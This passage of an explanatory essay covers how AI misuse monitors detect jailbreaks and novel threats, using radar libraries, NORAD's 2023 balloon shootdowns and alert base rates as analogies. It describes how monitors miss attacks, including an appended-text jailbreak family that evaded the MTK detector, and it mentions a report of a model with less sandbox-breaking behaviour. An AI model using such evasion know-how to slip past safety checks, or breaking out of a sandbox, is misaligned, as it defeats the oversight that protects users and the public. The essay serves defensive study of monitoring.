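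This does not contradict AISI's finding, because different attackers with more time or money might break the two models that held. The $14,000 is best read as a minimum for the attacks FAR.AI tried. A budget is still more informative than the percentage of attacks blocked, because it indicates who could afford to get through. It also highlights the weakest model, which matters because attackers can choose which company's model to use.

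In principle, a monitor can also become less strict without becoming easier to evade. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. These statements could both be true if most of the blocks it dropped were false alarms on familiar, harmless work. But Fable 5 defended against unfamiliar attacks partly by blocking doubtful requests, so a comparison on known attacks alone would not show whether Fable 5.2 kept that protection.

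### Misuse that nobody notices

Researchers testing a monitor know about every attack because they or their volunteers sent it, but when a deployed monitor misses real misuse, the company usually has to discover it some other way.

Anthropic learned from outside testers and people competing for prizes about jailbreaks that could defeat its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, according to its February 2026 risk report. More than 100 of the prize competitors were active in an average month. Anthropic also pays firms to search the web, including criminal marketplaces, for universal jailbreaks. These firms had found none since May 2025, but Anthropic says it cannot tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

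The company says many of the jailbreaks it knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses may also block some jailbreaks that nobody has reported. This is plausible for jailbreaks that resemble the known ones, but less so for the best-hidden methods, which may have stayed hidden because they are different.

Slower checks on past conversations could provide better evidence of what the live monitor misses. They don't keep a user waiting, so they can use more computing power and may catch misuse that it missed. In May 2025 Anthropic described such checks as a way to find jailbreaks in use and to measure how often people discover them. By February 2026 it had lowered their priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

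A monitor can flag misuse without any reviewer finding out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking for people working for Anthropic's suppliers. The setting also switched off the records of what the classifiers flagged, so no alert reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed in the affected period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.

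Anthropic could search for the missed cases because it still had the conversations, much as Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's log to date old attacks. But the second model is also a monitor, so it may have flagged harmless biology or missed misuse that the original classifiers could not recognise either. The actual amount of misuse could therefore be higher or lower than the count of 1,197.

The Fable 5 jailbreak became public within days of the model's release. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreign citizens from using it. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. A serious gap can come to light this quickly, but we cannot infer from this case how many others remained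 unreported.

Threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse campaigns they have stopped, have the same limitation. They can show that a type of misuse exists and how the people behind it worked. But a company can describe only the campaigns that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from its reports what share of misuse it catches. An increase in reported cases could come from more misuse or better detection.

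Such reports would be more informative if they always included how each campaign was first discovered. Suppose a company's monitor flags 40 campaigns in a year, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the campaigns that outsiders found. If it also caught half of all campaigns, there were about 80 in total. The company knows of 50 (40 + 20 − 10), so about 30 went unnoticed.

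Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It works only if being caught once does not affect the chance of being caught again, which is probably not true of misuse. An attacker who leaves few traces for a monitor may also leave few for outsiders, so the true number of unnoticed campaigns may be higher than 30.

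## Can a detector tell that an input is unlike anything it knows?

Most AI misuse monitors have no equivalent of the "U" on the CH-47 helicopter's display. Novelty detection could supply one by flagging inputs that are unlike known data, whether or not they are harmful. It can work well when new inputs differ clearly from familiar ones, but no known method works in every setting. Most of what it flags in ordinary traffic is likely to be harmless.

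### When a classifier should decline to choose

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input when its confidence is low. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule compares the harm of a wrong label with the drawback of declining, which might be the time a person then spends on the input.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and *d* for declining to choose one. If the most likely label has probability *p*, choosing it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected penalty is also 1 − *p*. Declining has the lower penalty when *d* is less than 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* being below 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.2, the classifier should decline whenever its highest probability is below 0.8.

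A receiver that has to choose between a missile radar and a harbour radar might put the chance of a missile radar at 70 per cent. Choosing that label would carry an average penalty of 0.3, so the receiver should decline and take the smaller penalty of 0.2. At 90 per cent, the average penalty for choosing the label would be only 0.1, so the receiver should choose it. The exact probability doesn't matter once it passes the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

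The simple rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If mistaking a missile radar for a harbour radar carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the receiver should choose "harbour" only when the chance of a missile radar was below 2 per cent (10 × 0.02 = 0.2).

Chow's rule works for a signal that resembles both radars but can fail for one that resembles neither. Suppose the two radars are equally common, and a typical signal from either has a likelihood of about 0.01, meaning that the radar would produce that measurement about once in 100 signals. A new signal has a likelihood of 0.000001 under the missile radar and 0.000000001 under the harbour radar, so neither is a plausible source. But the classifier compares the two likelihoods only with each other, so it calculates the probability of a missile radar as 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.000000001), or 99.9 per cent.

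That is far above the 80 per cent threshold, so the classifier applies the wrong label. Its probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent across its existing classes, so it cannot assign any probability to a class that nobody has described.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where known classes are hard to tell apart, from novelty rejection, where the input is too different from the training examples. More data may not resolve ambiguity, because two radars can produce the same measurements. Novel inputs can appear because the training data left something out, a sensor has broken, or somebody has designed an input to mislead the classifier.

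Engineers can put a novelty detector in front of an existing classifier as a separate filter, since it only has to compare each input with the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter is simple to build but cannot use information about where the classifier tends to go wrong.

### Putting a limit on each label

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the problem. Nearly all image recognition tests at the time were closed, meaning that every class in the test had also appeared in training. In open-set recognition, the test also includes classes absent from training, and the classifier must be able to label an input "unknown".

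Training the classifier on examples of everything else is impractical. Scheirer and colleagues quote a remark that positive examples are all alike, but "each negative example is negative in its own way". A biologist can collect pictures of one species of fish, but not of every other object that might appear in front of the camera.

Scheirer and colleagues' main example is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It draws a boundary between the known groups and labels everything on one side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon that falls on that side is therefore labeled a dog. They measure this problem as open space risk, the share of a label's region that lies far from the training examples of that label.

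Suppose a classifier labels every pulse interval from 130 to 530 microseconds as the hostile radar in the earlier example, whose known intervals run from 480 to 520. The labelled range is 400 microseconds wide, and 360 of those lie outside the known values, so the open space risk is 90 per cent. Raising the lower limit to 470 narrows the range to 60 microseconds, of which 20 lie outside the known values, and the risk falls to 33 per cent.

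Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary in much the same way. It then adjusts both boundaries to balance open space risk against mistakes on the training data, because boundaries that are too tight would reject genuine examples.

A radar library already has such limits, at each end of every stored range, but many trained classifiers do not.

### Measuring how typical an input is

A detector can also measure how far an input lies from the known data. Suppose the hostile radar's pulse interval averages 500 microseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and the harbour radar's averages 545 with a standard deviation of 5. A signal at 620 is 12 standard deviations from the first average and 15 from the second. A classifier limited to these two radars would choose the hostile one with near certainty, while a distance score with a cutoff of three standard deviations would mark the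 signal as unmatched.

The same score would miss the new version of the hostile radar, because its pulse interval of 540 is only one standard deviation from the harbour radar's average. A novelty score can flag an input only if it is unusual in the features the score measures.

A text detector can measure distances between the same kind of number lists that a similarity search compares. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared two such distances in *Trust The Typical*, using 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. They tested how often each distance ranked the toxic text as more unusual in random pairs of one safe and one toxic text, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Straight-line distance from the average safe text was right in about 73 per cent of pairs. A distance that allows for how safe texts normally vary, similar to counting in standard deviations, was right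 in 94 per cent.

Density scores estimate how probable an input is under the known data, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the input resembles that data. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though a real run usually has about 60 heads and almost never has 100. A density score would therefore rate 100 heads as the most normal sequence.

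The lists of numbers that represent text behave similarly. Ganguly and colleagues found that safe texts formed a thin shell around their average instead of clustering at the centre, so a text very close to the average would be unusual. Their detector therefore checks where a new text lies relative to the safe texts nearest to it.

### What theory rules out

Better scores cannot completely solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a detector trained only on known classes can learn to recognise unknown ones. They call the task learnable if, in every situation the detector might face, its errors approach the lowest level possible for that type of detector as the training data grow.

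A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no method can learn the best detection rule in every case if known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose a known radar and an unknown one can both have a pulse interval of 500 microseconds. The best rule accepts signals with that interval if the unknown radar is rare and flags them if it is common. The training data contain only signals from the known radar, so they are the same in both cases, and no amount of them can show which rule is right.

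Removing the overlap is not always enough, because an unknown class might begin just beyond the known examples, and a limited sample does not show exactly where the known class ends. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detectors built from a standard kind of neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every situation, but Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under some realistic conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere, and that different settings need different methods.

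Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, because detectors work reasonably well in practice. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring one amount of training data to be enough for every case. If the amount can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive. This improves the theory, but a company would still not know in advance how much data its own case needed.

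### Novelty scores on requests to language models

Ganguly and colleagues built their detector, T3, from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. For each test set, they chose a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the harmful texts and counted how many safe prompts the detector also flagged. The table gives results for the version of T3 that did best on hate speech.

| Harmful test set | Safe prompts flagged |
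|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 4% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 45% |
| HarmBench | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68% |
| XSTest (short, plainly worded questions) | 88% |

T3 is a large improvement on the older novelty scores in the comparison, most of which flagged more than 90 per cent of safe prompts. It also beat trained safety classifiers on some sets, such as AdvBench, where PolyGuard flagged 67 per cent of safe prompts. But on HarmBench, a version of Llama Guard flagged 36 per cent, fewer than T3.

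The best results may be partly due to the design of the test. The safe examples were instructions and questions for an AI assistant, while the hate speech came from social media. A detector could separate them by recognising social media posts, without detecting the hatred. T3 also did almost perfectly on harmful prompts about human resources, but the safe prompts covered general subjects, so recognising the subject might have been enough. It did much worse on harmful requests that resemble the ordinary questions people ask an assistant.

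Ganguly and colleagues calculated each false alarm rate at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the set being tested. A company facing a new threat has no examples of it, so it could not set the threshold that way.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a detector, MTK, that uses the model's internal activations. At several stages of the model's processing, MTK finds the known harmless prompts closest to the new one and counts how many known harmful prompts are even closer. These counts form the prompt's profile, and MTK flags prompts whose profiles are unusual for harmless prompts.

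On the small model Llama-2, MTK caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks while flagging 5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2 per cent of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as questions about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. On another model, it caught 85 per cent of jailbreaks from attackers who knew how it worked.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, retested MTK and found that its false alarm rate depended on which harmless prompts they used. They set the threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms on Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The office printer in the earlier network example posed the same problem, because real activity is more varied than the examples that define normal.

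When the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts, false alarms returned to about 5 per cent, but MTK caught fewer attacks. Average detection across 12 families of jailbreak fell from 96.5 to 57 per cent on Llama-2, and from 93.3 to 74.2 per cent on Llama-3. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, MTK caught between 12.5 and 36.9 per cent of attacks on the four models. At that limit, no other detector they tested that uses a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6 per cent.

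The averages also hide some near-total failures. One family of attacks, SAA, adds specially chosen text to the end of a harmful request. In a test of 850 such requests on Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7 per cent. It caught 96.9 per cent when the researchers removed the added text, which had made the requests look more ordinary by MTK's measure.

A much simpler novelty score, based on how low a probability a language model assigns to the wording, caught all the SAA prompts in the main test on Llama-3. But it caught only 23 per cent of jailbreaks on average, because many jailbreaks use fluent, ordinary sentences. The two scores measure different kinds of unfamiliarity, so a company might benefit from using both, although it would also get more false alarms than with either one alone.

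MTK also needs something like a threat library. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of its harmful reference prompts with examples resembling SAA, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral, the same change slightly reduced detection of SAA and cut average detection of the other families from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent. Adding an entry to a radar library can also create confusion, as in the harbour radar example, but an analyst can at least see which ranges overlap.

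### Recognising a new kind of attack

Novelty detection may be easier to use when a company already knows it is under attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* describes detectors that check whether a sequence of jailbreak attempts comes from a known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular model.

For each known source, the detector measures how far a prompt lies from that source's examples, then calculates what share of the stored examples lie at least as far away. If 4 out of 199 do, the share is (1 + 4) ÷ (199 + 1), or 2.5 per cent, because the new prompt is counted too. A small share is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source. The detector reports a new source only when this evidence is strong for every known source, just as a radar goes unmatched only when it fits no entry in the threat library.

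One odd prompt could be a coincidence, so a version called Persist-3 averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if the average stays above a threshold three times in a row. The researchers compare this with an old radar rule that also requires repeated detections before raising an alarm. Persist-3 detected 45.8 per cent of new sources. An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole sequence detected 64.8 per cent, but prompts from an earlier source can influence its result for longer.

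Either version would help a company learn that attackers had changed their methods, but would do little against someone who needs only one successful prompt. Both depend on something else to identify the attempts as attacks.

An ordinary classifier may also recognise new attacks without measuring novelty. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test in which researchers left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time. The classifier caught every example of one missing type and missed 8 per cent of another. Several of the types belonged to the same broader group, so the classifier had probably learned features that the missing type shared with related types. The test is good evidence that classifiers can generalise to related attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks unrelated to any in the training data.

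Novelty scores can also be used to monitor the model's own behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many of them on models trained to behave oddly in certain circumstances. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task, consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need further work before high-stakes use.

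### Most unusual requests are harmless

Even a perfect novelty detector would flag some harmless inputs and miss some misuse. A poem in a rare dialect, a pasted error log and a question about an obscure parasite are harmless, but may be unlike anything in the known data. A request to write a convincing email from a bank may look like thousands of ordinary business requests, even if the user plans to use the email to steal passwords.

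Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, and that half of these and 2 per cent of the harmless ones look unusual. A detector that flagged every unusual request would flag 500 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. Only about 2.4 per cent of its alerts would be for harmful requests, and it would miss half of the misuse. Measuring novelty more accurately would not change these numbers, because the detector already flags every unusual request and no others.

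Ganguly and colleagues reply that attackers have to depart from ordinary language to get past a model's defences. This is reasonable for some jailbreaks, especially those that add strings of gibberish, but less convincing when people ask for something harmful in plain words or divide a task into innocent-looking steps. T3's results support the objection, since it had the most trouble with plainly worded questions.

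A novelty score is therefore more useful alongside other evidence than on its own. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's approach to unfamiliar inputs and recommends combining two scores, one for how unlike the known data the input is and one for how likely the classifier's label is to be wrong. A misuse monitor could similarly combine novelty with a check on the topic. An unfamiliar request about growing viruses might justify a closer look, while an equally unfamiliar request for a poem probably would not.

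### Judging a radar by what it does

Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to help an aircraft recognise and counter threats during a flight, including some that are not in its library. It addresses the objection more directly because it checks for signs of hostile behaviour as well as unfamiliar signals. According to Vedula and colleagues, such a system would analyse when, where and how a radar changes its signals and where it points its beam. A radar that suddenly turns on, changes its signal and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft may be a threat, even if it matches no library entry.

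Behaviour could distinguish the two radars that the simple library could not tell apart. The harbour radar sweeps steadily round the harbour all day, while the new missile radar might start up as the aircraft approaches and then follow it. Behaviour would be a weaker clue if the missile radar could track the aircraft while continuing to sweep.

Vedula and colleagues stress that although cognitive systems can reach a judgement without a predefined library, they "must still be trained on data from such libraries". The systems also work much better with good intelligence about the radars in the area. A system has to learn from known radars what a search or an attack usually looks like, so an enemy that used a new radar in an entirely new way could still mislead it.

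The lack of suitable data may be the biggest obstacle. Recorded signals are often poor in quality and rarely have reliable labels, so face-recognition methods do not transfer easily. Vedula and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 80 per cent of the work on a machine-learning system goes into collecting and preparing data. One alternative is an expert system, which follows rules drawn from interviews with human analysts. It may be less powerful, but it does not need vast numbers of battlefield recordings.

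The technology was immature when Vedula and colleagues did their research in 2021. That March, the US Air Force asked companies for ways to handle complex emitters outside the F-15's library, and required only that the technology had reached the laboratory stage. AI identification has since reached the F-35, at least in the recent Project Overwatch test flights. Vedula and colleagues recommended introducing cognitive systems first on support aircraft, such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint, which collects radio signals. The systems could learn from real signals there, and gather recordings for training later systems, before being installed in fighters.

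## What does it cost to alert people to everything unmatched?

A novelty detector only helps if somebody can deal with what it flags, which can be hard. In February 2023, just after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), changed its radar filters to pick up more slow objects. Within days, American fighters had shot down three more objects, all of which were probably harmless balloons.

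The work of handling alerts for everything unmatched depends mainly on how many harmless things go unmatched and how hard each one is to check. NORAD had only a few alerts, but each one could require sending fighters. An AI company might have 100,000 alerts a day, each of which someone could check in minutes.

### What the radar filters removed

Air defence radars pick up birds, weather and dust as well as aircraft. Most of this clutter moves slowly, so the system discards anything below a chosen speed. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, called these speed filters "velocity gates" at a press briefing on 12 February 2023 (transcript in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). Operators can also filter by altitude.

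Suppose a gate removes everything slower than 60 knots. A bomber at 450 knots passes, but a flock of geese at 35 knots and a balloon at 40 disappear. Lowering the gate to 30 knots brings both back. A gate at 38 knots would keep the balloon and remove the geese, but only until the wind changed.

NORAD's old sensor settings suited the threats it was looking for. Its deputy commander, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that NORAD had set up its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had also worked on detecting cruise missiles (openparliament.ca).

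NORAD had missed four earlier Chinese balloons. "We did not detect those threats," its commander, Gen. Glen VanHerck, said in a briefing (Department of Defense, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, 2023). Intelligence agencies later identified the balloons from other sources and told NORAD. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) lists sightings near Texas, Florida, Hawaii and Guam.

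The velocity gates may not explain all four misses. VanHerck blamed a "domain awareness gap" without giving details. The main chain of warning radars is in Canada and Alaska, according to Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD's warning system* (2023), so a balloon near Guam was probably out of its range.

VanHerck had known about the balloon programme since August 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, but NORAD did not change the gates then. When a reporter asked why, he said NORAD had seen no need until the fifth balloon showed how slowly such objects moved. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defence, added that this balloon was different because it crossed the continental United States.

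On 27 January 2023, the American military command for the Indo-Pacific region warned NORAD that the fifth balloon was flying north of the Aleutian Islands, according to Glesby and Lackenbauer. NORAD therefore did not have to rely on the gates alone to detect it. NORAD tracked the balloon, which was up to 200 feet tall, as it approached Alaska. An F-22 shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

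### Three objects in three days

NORAD then reviewed its data and adjusted the filters to show slower objects with weaker radar echoes. Pelletier acknowledged that this risked more false contacts, such as birds and windblown dust.

On 10 February an F-22 shot down an object about the size of a small car off the north coast of Alaska. Another F-22 shot down a second object over Canada's Yukon territory the next day. On 12 February an F-16 shot down a third over Lake Huron, after its first missile missed.

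The Lake Huron object took a lot of work. NORAD first detected a contact on the afternoon of 11 February, about 70 miles north of the American border. VanHerck sent F-15s from Oregon with a refuelling aircraft, but they arrived shortly before dark and had no data link to let the ground radars guide them. The pilots found nothing, the radar operators lost the contact, and NORAD judged it an anomaly.

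Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object. The next day's operation involved more American fighters, another refuelling aircraft and a radar plane, and Canada sent two fighters and a tanker. Even at close range, the pilots were unsure what the object was. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes cockpit recordings in which one pilot says, "I wouldn't really call it a balloon", and later one decides, "I'm gonna call it a balloon."

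VanHerck judged that none of the three objects was a military threat. President Biden ordered them shot down because they were a hazard to airliners and officials could not rule out spying. The government knew where the Chinese balloon came from but had let it fly for days, partly because it flew above airliners and its wreckage could have killed people on the ground. But Dalton also said that officials acted "out of an abundance of caution" because they could not tell what the newer objects were.

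### What the objects probably were

By 16 February the intelligence agencies had concluded that all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions, as Biden (2023) said in *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial Objects*. Nothing connected them to China's programme. Later evidence supports the agencies' conclusion, more strongly for some of the objects than for others.

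The evidence is strongest for the object shot down over Lake Huron. A video the Pentagon released in May 2026 shows a roughly round object, with a line hanging below it, bursting like a balloon. A Canadian air force report suggested that it was a weather balloon from a US National Weather Service station in Michigan. Canadian police also recovered a module made by a company that sells weather equipment, according to TWZ's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed*. The police found no security concern, but one police official wrote at the time that the module might not have come from the shootdown.

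The Yukon object may have belonged to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, a hobby club. One of the club's balloons, 32 inches across and costing less than $100, was on its seventh trip round the world when it sent its last signal near south-west Alaska. Its projected path crossed the Yukon. The club said there was too little evidence to be sure, and searchers found no wreckage.

Nobody recovered the Alaskan object either, and its owner is unknown. Trevithick reports that in 2026 a Canadian NORAD commander described one of the objects, apparently this one, as a white balloon belonging to "either research or a state actor". Sean Kirkpatrick, a former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three were balloons. It is therefore fairly safe to call them balloons, but less certain that the Alaskan one was harmless.

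If the Yukon object was the hobby club's balloon, the United States used a missile worth about $400,000 to destroy something worth less than $100. The $400,000 excludes the cost of the search that followed. Canadian police, soldiers and aircraft helped search 3,000 square kilometres of snowy mountains before officials called it off six days after the shootdown.

### Different filters or closer attention?

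NORAD changed its filters around the time its staff started looking harder. VanHerck credited the new gates with the extra detections but also mentioned "a heightened alert". Dalton said the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the increase, while Pelletier thought they had probably made the detections possible. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told reporters that officials were seeing more partly because "we're looking for more", as reported in DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023). Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

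NORAD's staff had also been filtering contacts. Steven Armstrong, a senior NORAD official, described their old routine in *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups* (Schogol, 2024). If a contact had a poor-quality track and appeared near bad weather or migrating birds, operators would quickly conclude that it was an anomaly. After February 2023 they examined such contacts more carefully. Before then, operators could therefore have dismissed a balloon that got through the old gates.

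The two effects multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old gates let through 10 balloons a week and operators followed up one in ten, or one balloon a week.

| | Operators follow up 1 in 10 | Operators follow up half |
|---|---|---|
| Old gates (10 balloons get through) | 1 | 5 |
| New gates (40 balloons get through) | 4 | 20 |

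Changing only the gates adds three balloons a week and changing only the operators' habits adds four, but changing both adds 19. NORAD could measure the effects separately by replaying its stored radar data through the old and new gates, but it has not published such a comparison. Glesby and Lackenbauer, citing the 12 February briefing, write that NORAD did not routinely analyse up to 98 per cent of its raw radar data, but that figure is not in the Department of Defense's transcript.

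Neither change fully explains the shootdowns. NORAD had sent up fighters before to check contacts it could not explain, some of which may have been birds or weather, but VanHerck believed that neither of the commands he led had previously shot down an object in American airspace. After the Chinese balloon, officials were both more likely to notice an unidentified contact and more willing to act on it.

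### Ten million conversations a day

An AI company could face the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with its model. A hundred are harmful, and 40 of those match no known pattern of misuse. The company adds a novelty detector that flags 1 per cent of all conversations and catches half of the 40.

The detector raises 100,000 alerts a day, and 20 of them are the unmatched harmful conversations it was meant to find. At two minutes per alert, checking every alert would take about 3,300 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 400 people. These reviewers would also read nearly 100,000 conversations from users who had done nothing wrong, which many users would consider a serious invasion of privacy.

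Flagging fewer conversations reduces the work but also catches less misuse. The numbers of alerts and hours in the table below follow from the flag rate. The numbers of misuse cases caught are assumptions, chosen so that the most unusual conversations are the most likely to be harmful.

| Share of conversations flagged | Alerts a day | Caught, out of 40 | Review hours a day | Alerts per harmful conversation caught |
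|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2 | 33 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8 | 333 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 20 | 3,333 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 30 | 16,667 | About 16,700 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 40 | 333,333 | 250,000 |

As the rate rises, each additional harmful conversation takes more work to find. At the lowest rate, 0.1 per cent, reviewers spend about 17 hours for each one they find. Raising the rate to 1 per cent finds 12 more, at 250 hours each. Raising it from 1 to 5 per cent finds another 10, at more than 1,300 hours each.

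If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the 1 per cent detector costs about $100,000 a day, or $5,000 for each harmful conversation found. Whether that is too much depends on the harm. A company might pay it to find someone designing a biological weapon, but not to find someone writing spam.

A better detector would help reviewers more by raising fewer false alarms than by catching more harmful conversations. If the 1 per cent detector caught all 40 harmful conversations instead of 20, reviewers would still have 100,000 alerts to read, of which one in 2,500 would be for a harmful conversation. If it still caught 20 but flagged only 0.1 per cent of conversations, they would have 10,000 alerts to read, and one in 500 would be for a harmful conversation.

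The two-minute estimate may also be wrong. At ten seconds per alert, the work would fall to about 280 hours a day, but a reviewer who skims might miss a kind of misuse that nobody has described. Other alerts might take far longer, and some investigations end without an answer, as when F-15 pilots went to look for the object over Montana.

### How people treat alerts that are nearly always false

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. With the 1 per cent detector, a reviewer who checks 240 alerts in an eight-hour day would find a harmful one about once every 21 working days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.98 per cent of the time, so a manager who measured only accuracy would not notice. If reviewers became careless and missed half of the harmful conversations, they would find 10 a day instead of 20, for the same wages.

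The University of Texas lecture on intrusion detection warns that frequent false alarms can lead staff to disable or ignore a system. This is a teaching point rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened at the security centre with roughly 700,000 alerts for every confirmed incident. Staff there had muted some of the rules, so those rules could no longer alert anyone to a rare real attack.

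Armstrong's account of NORAD describes a similar habit. Operators had learned that poor-quality tracks near bad weather or birds were usually nothing, so they dismissed them quickly, and they were probably right in most cases. The account comes from an official explaining what the command has since improved. It is evidence that the habit existed, but it gives no figure for how many real objects the operators dismissed, so we can't tell from it how much damage the habit did.

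People sometimes act on false alarms rather than ignore them. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had learned to trust their system, and they acted on a false alarm within about a minute. In February 2023, officials who had just been publicly criticized for waiting to shoot down a real threat acted quickly against three objects that were probably harmless. An operator might have dismissed the same objects in January.

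A company could check its reviewers by secretly adding known harmful conversations to their queue. If it added 100 a day and reviewers reported 60, it would know that they were missing about 40 per cent of that kind, but not how many they missed of kinds that nobody had thought to add.

### Axelsson's argument

The figures for the AI company illustrate a general problem that Axelsson set out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. What matters to the person receiving an alarm is the chance that it is real. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless inputs that it flags, that chance is

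*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When attacks are very rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1, so even a small *f* can outweigh everything else.

Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) describe a computer network that produces a million records of activity a day. One security officer deals with one or two intrusions a day, each of which leaves about ten records. With two intrusions, 20 records in a million are signs of an attack.

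Suppose the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000. The officer gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of all alarms are real. If the detector caught just 14 of the 20, the figure would be 1.4 per cent, a difference the officer would hardly notice. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, there would be about 10 false alarms a day, and two-thirds of all alarms would be real. Axelsson therefore thought the false alarm rate would have to be around one in 100,000.

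The AI company's position is worse, because only four in a million of its conversations are harmful and unmatched. If it caught 20 of the 40 such conversations each day, it could wrongly flag only 20 others, or one in 500,000, for half of its alerts to be real. The false alarm rate in the example is 5,000 times higher.

### Ranking, grouping and waiting

One reply to Axelsson is that staff do not have to treat every alarm separately or give them all the same attention. The company could rank its 100,000 alerts and have people read only the top 1,000, which would take 33 hours. If the top 1,000 included 10 of the 20 harmful conversations, one in 100 of the alerts people read would be for a harmful conversation, compared with one in 5,000 of all alerts.

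That ranking would have to do 50 times better than chance, because a random selection of 1,000 alerts would contain a harmful conversation only about one day in five. It would have to use some other sign of harm, such as the topic or the user's history, and a novel threat may not show the expected signs. Ranking also hides whatever falls below the cut-off, as the CH-47 helicopter's display does with its limit of seven symbols.

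Grouping related records would almost eliminate the problem in Axelsson's example if false alarms were independent. Each intrusion leaves about ten records, so the officer could sort the million records into sets of ten related ones and investigate only sets with at least three alarms. A harmless set would reach three alarms only about once every 80 days, and a detector that caught 70 per cent of an intrusion's records would still find almost every intrusion.

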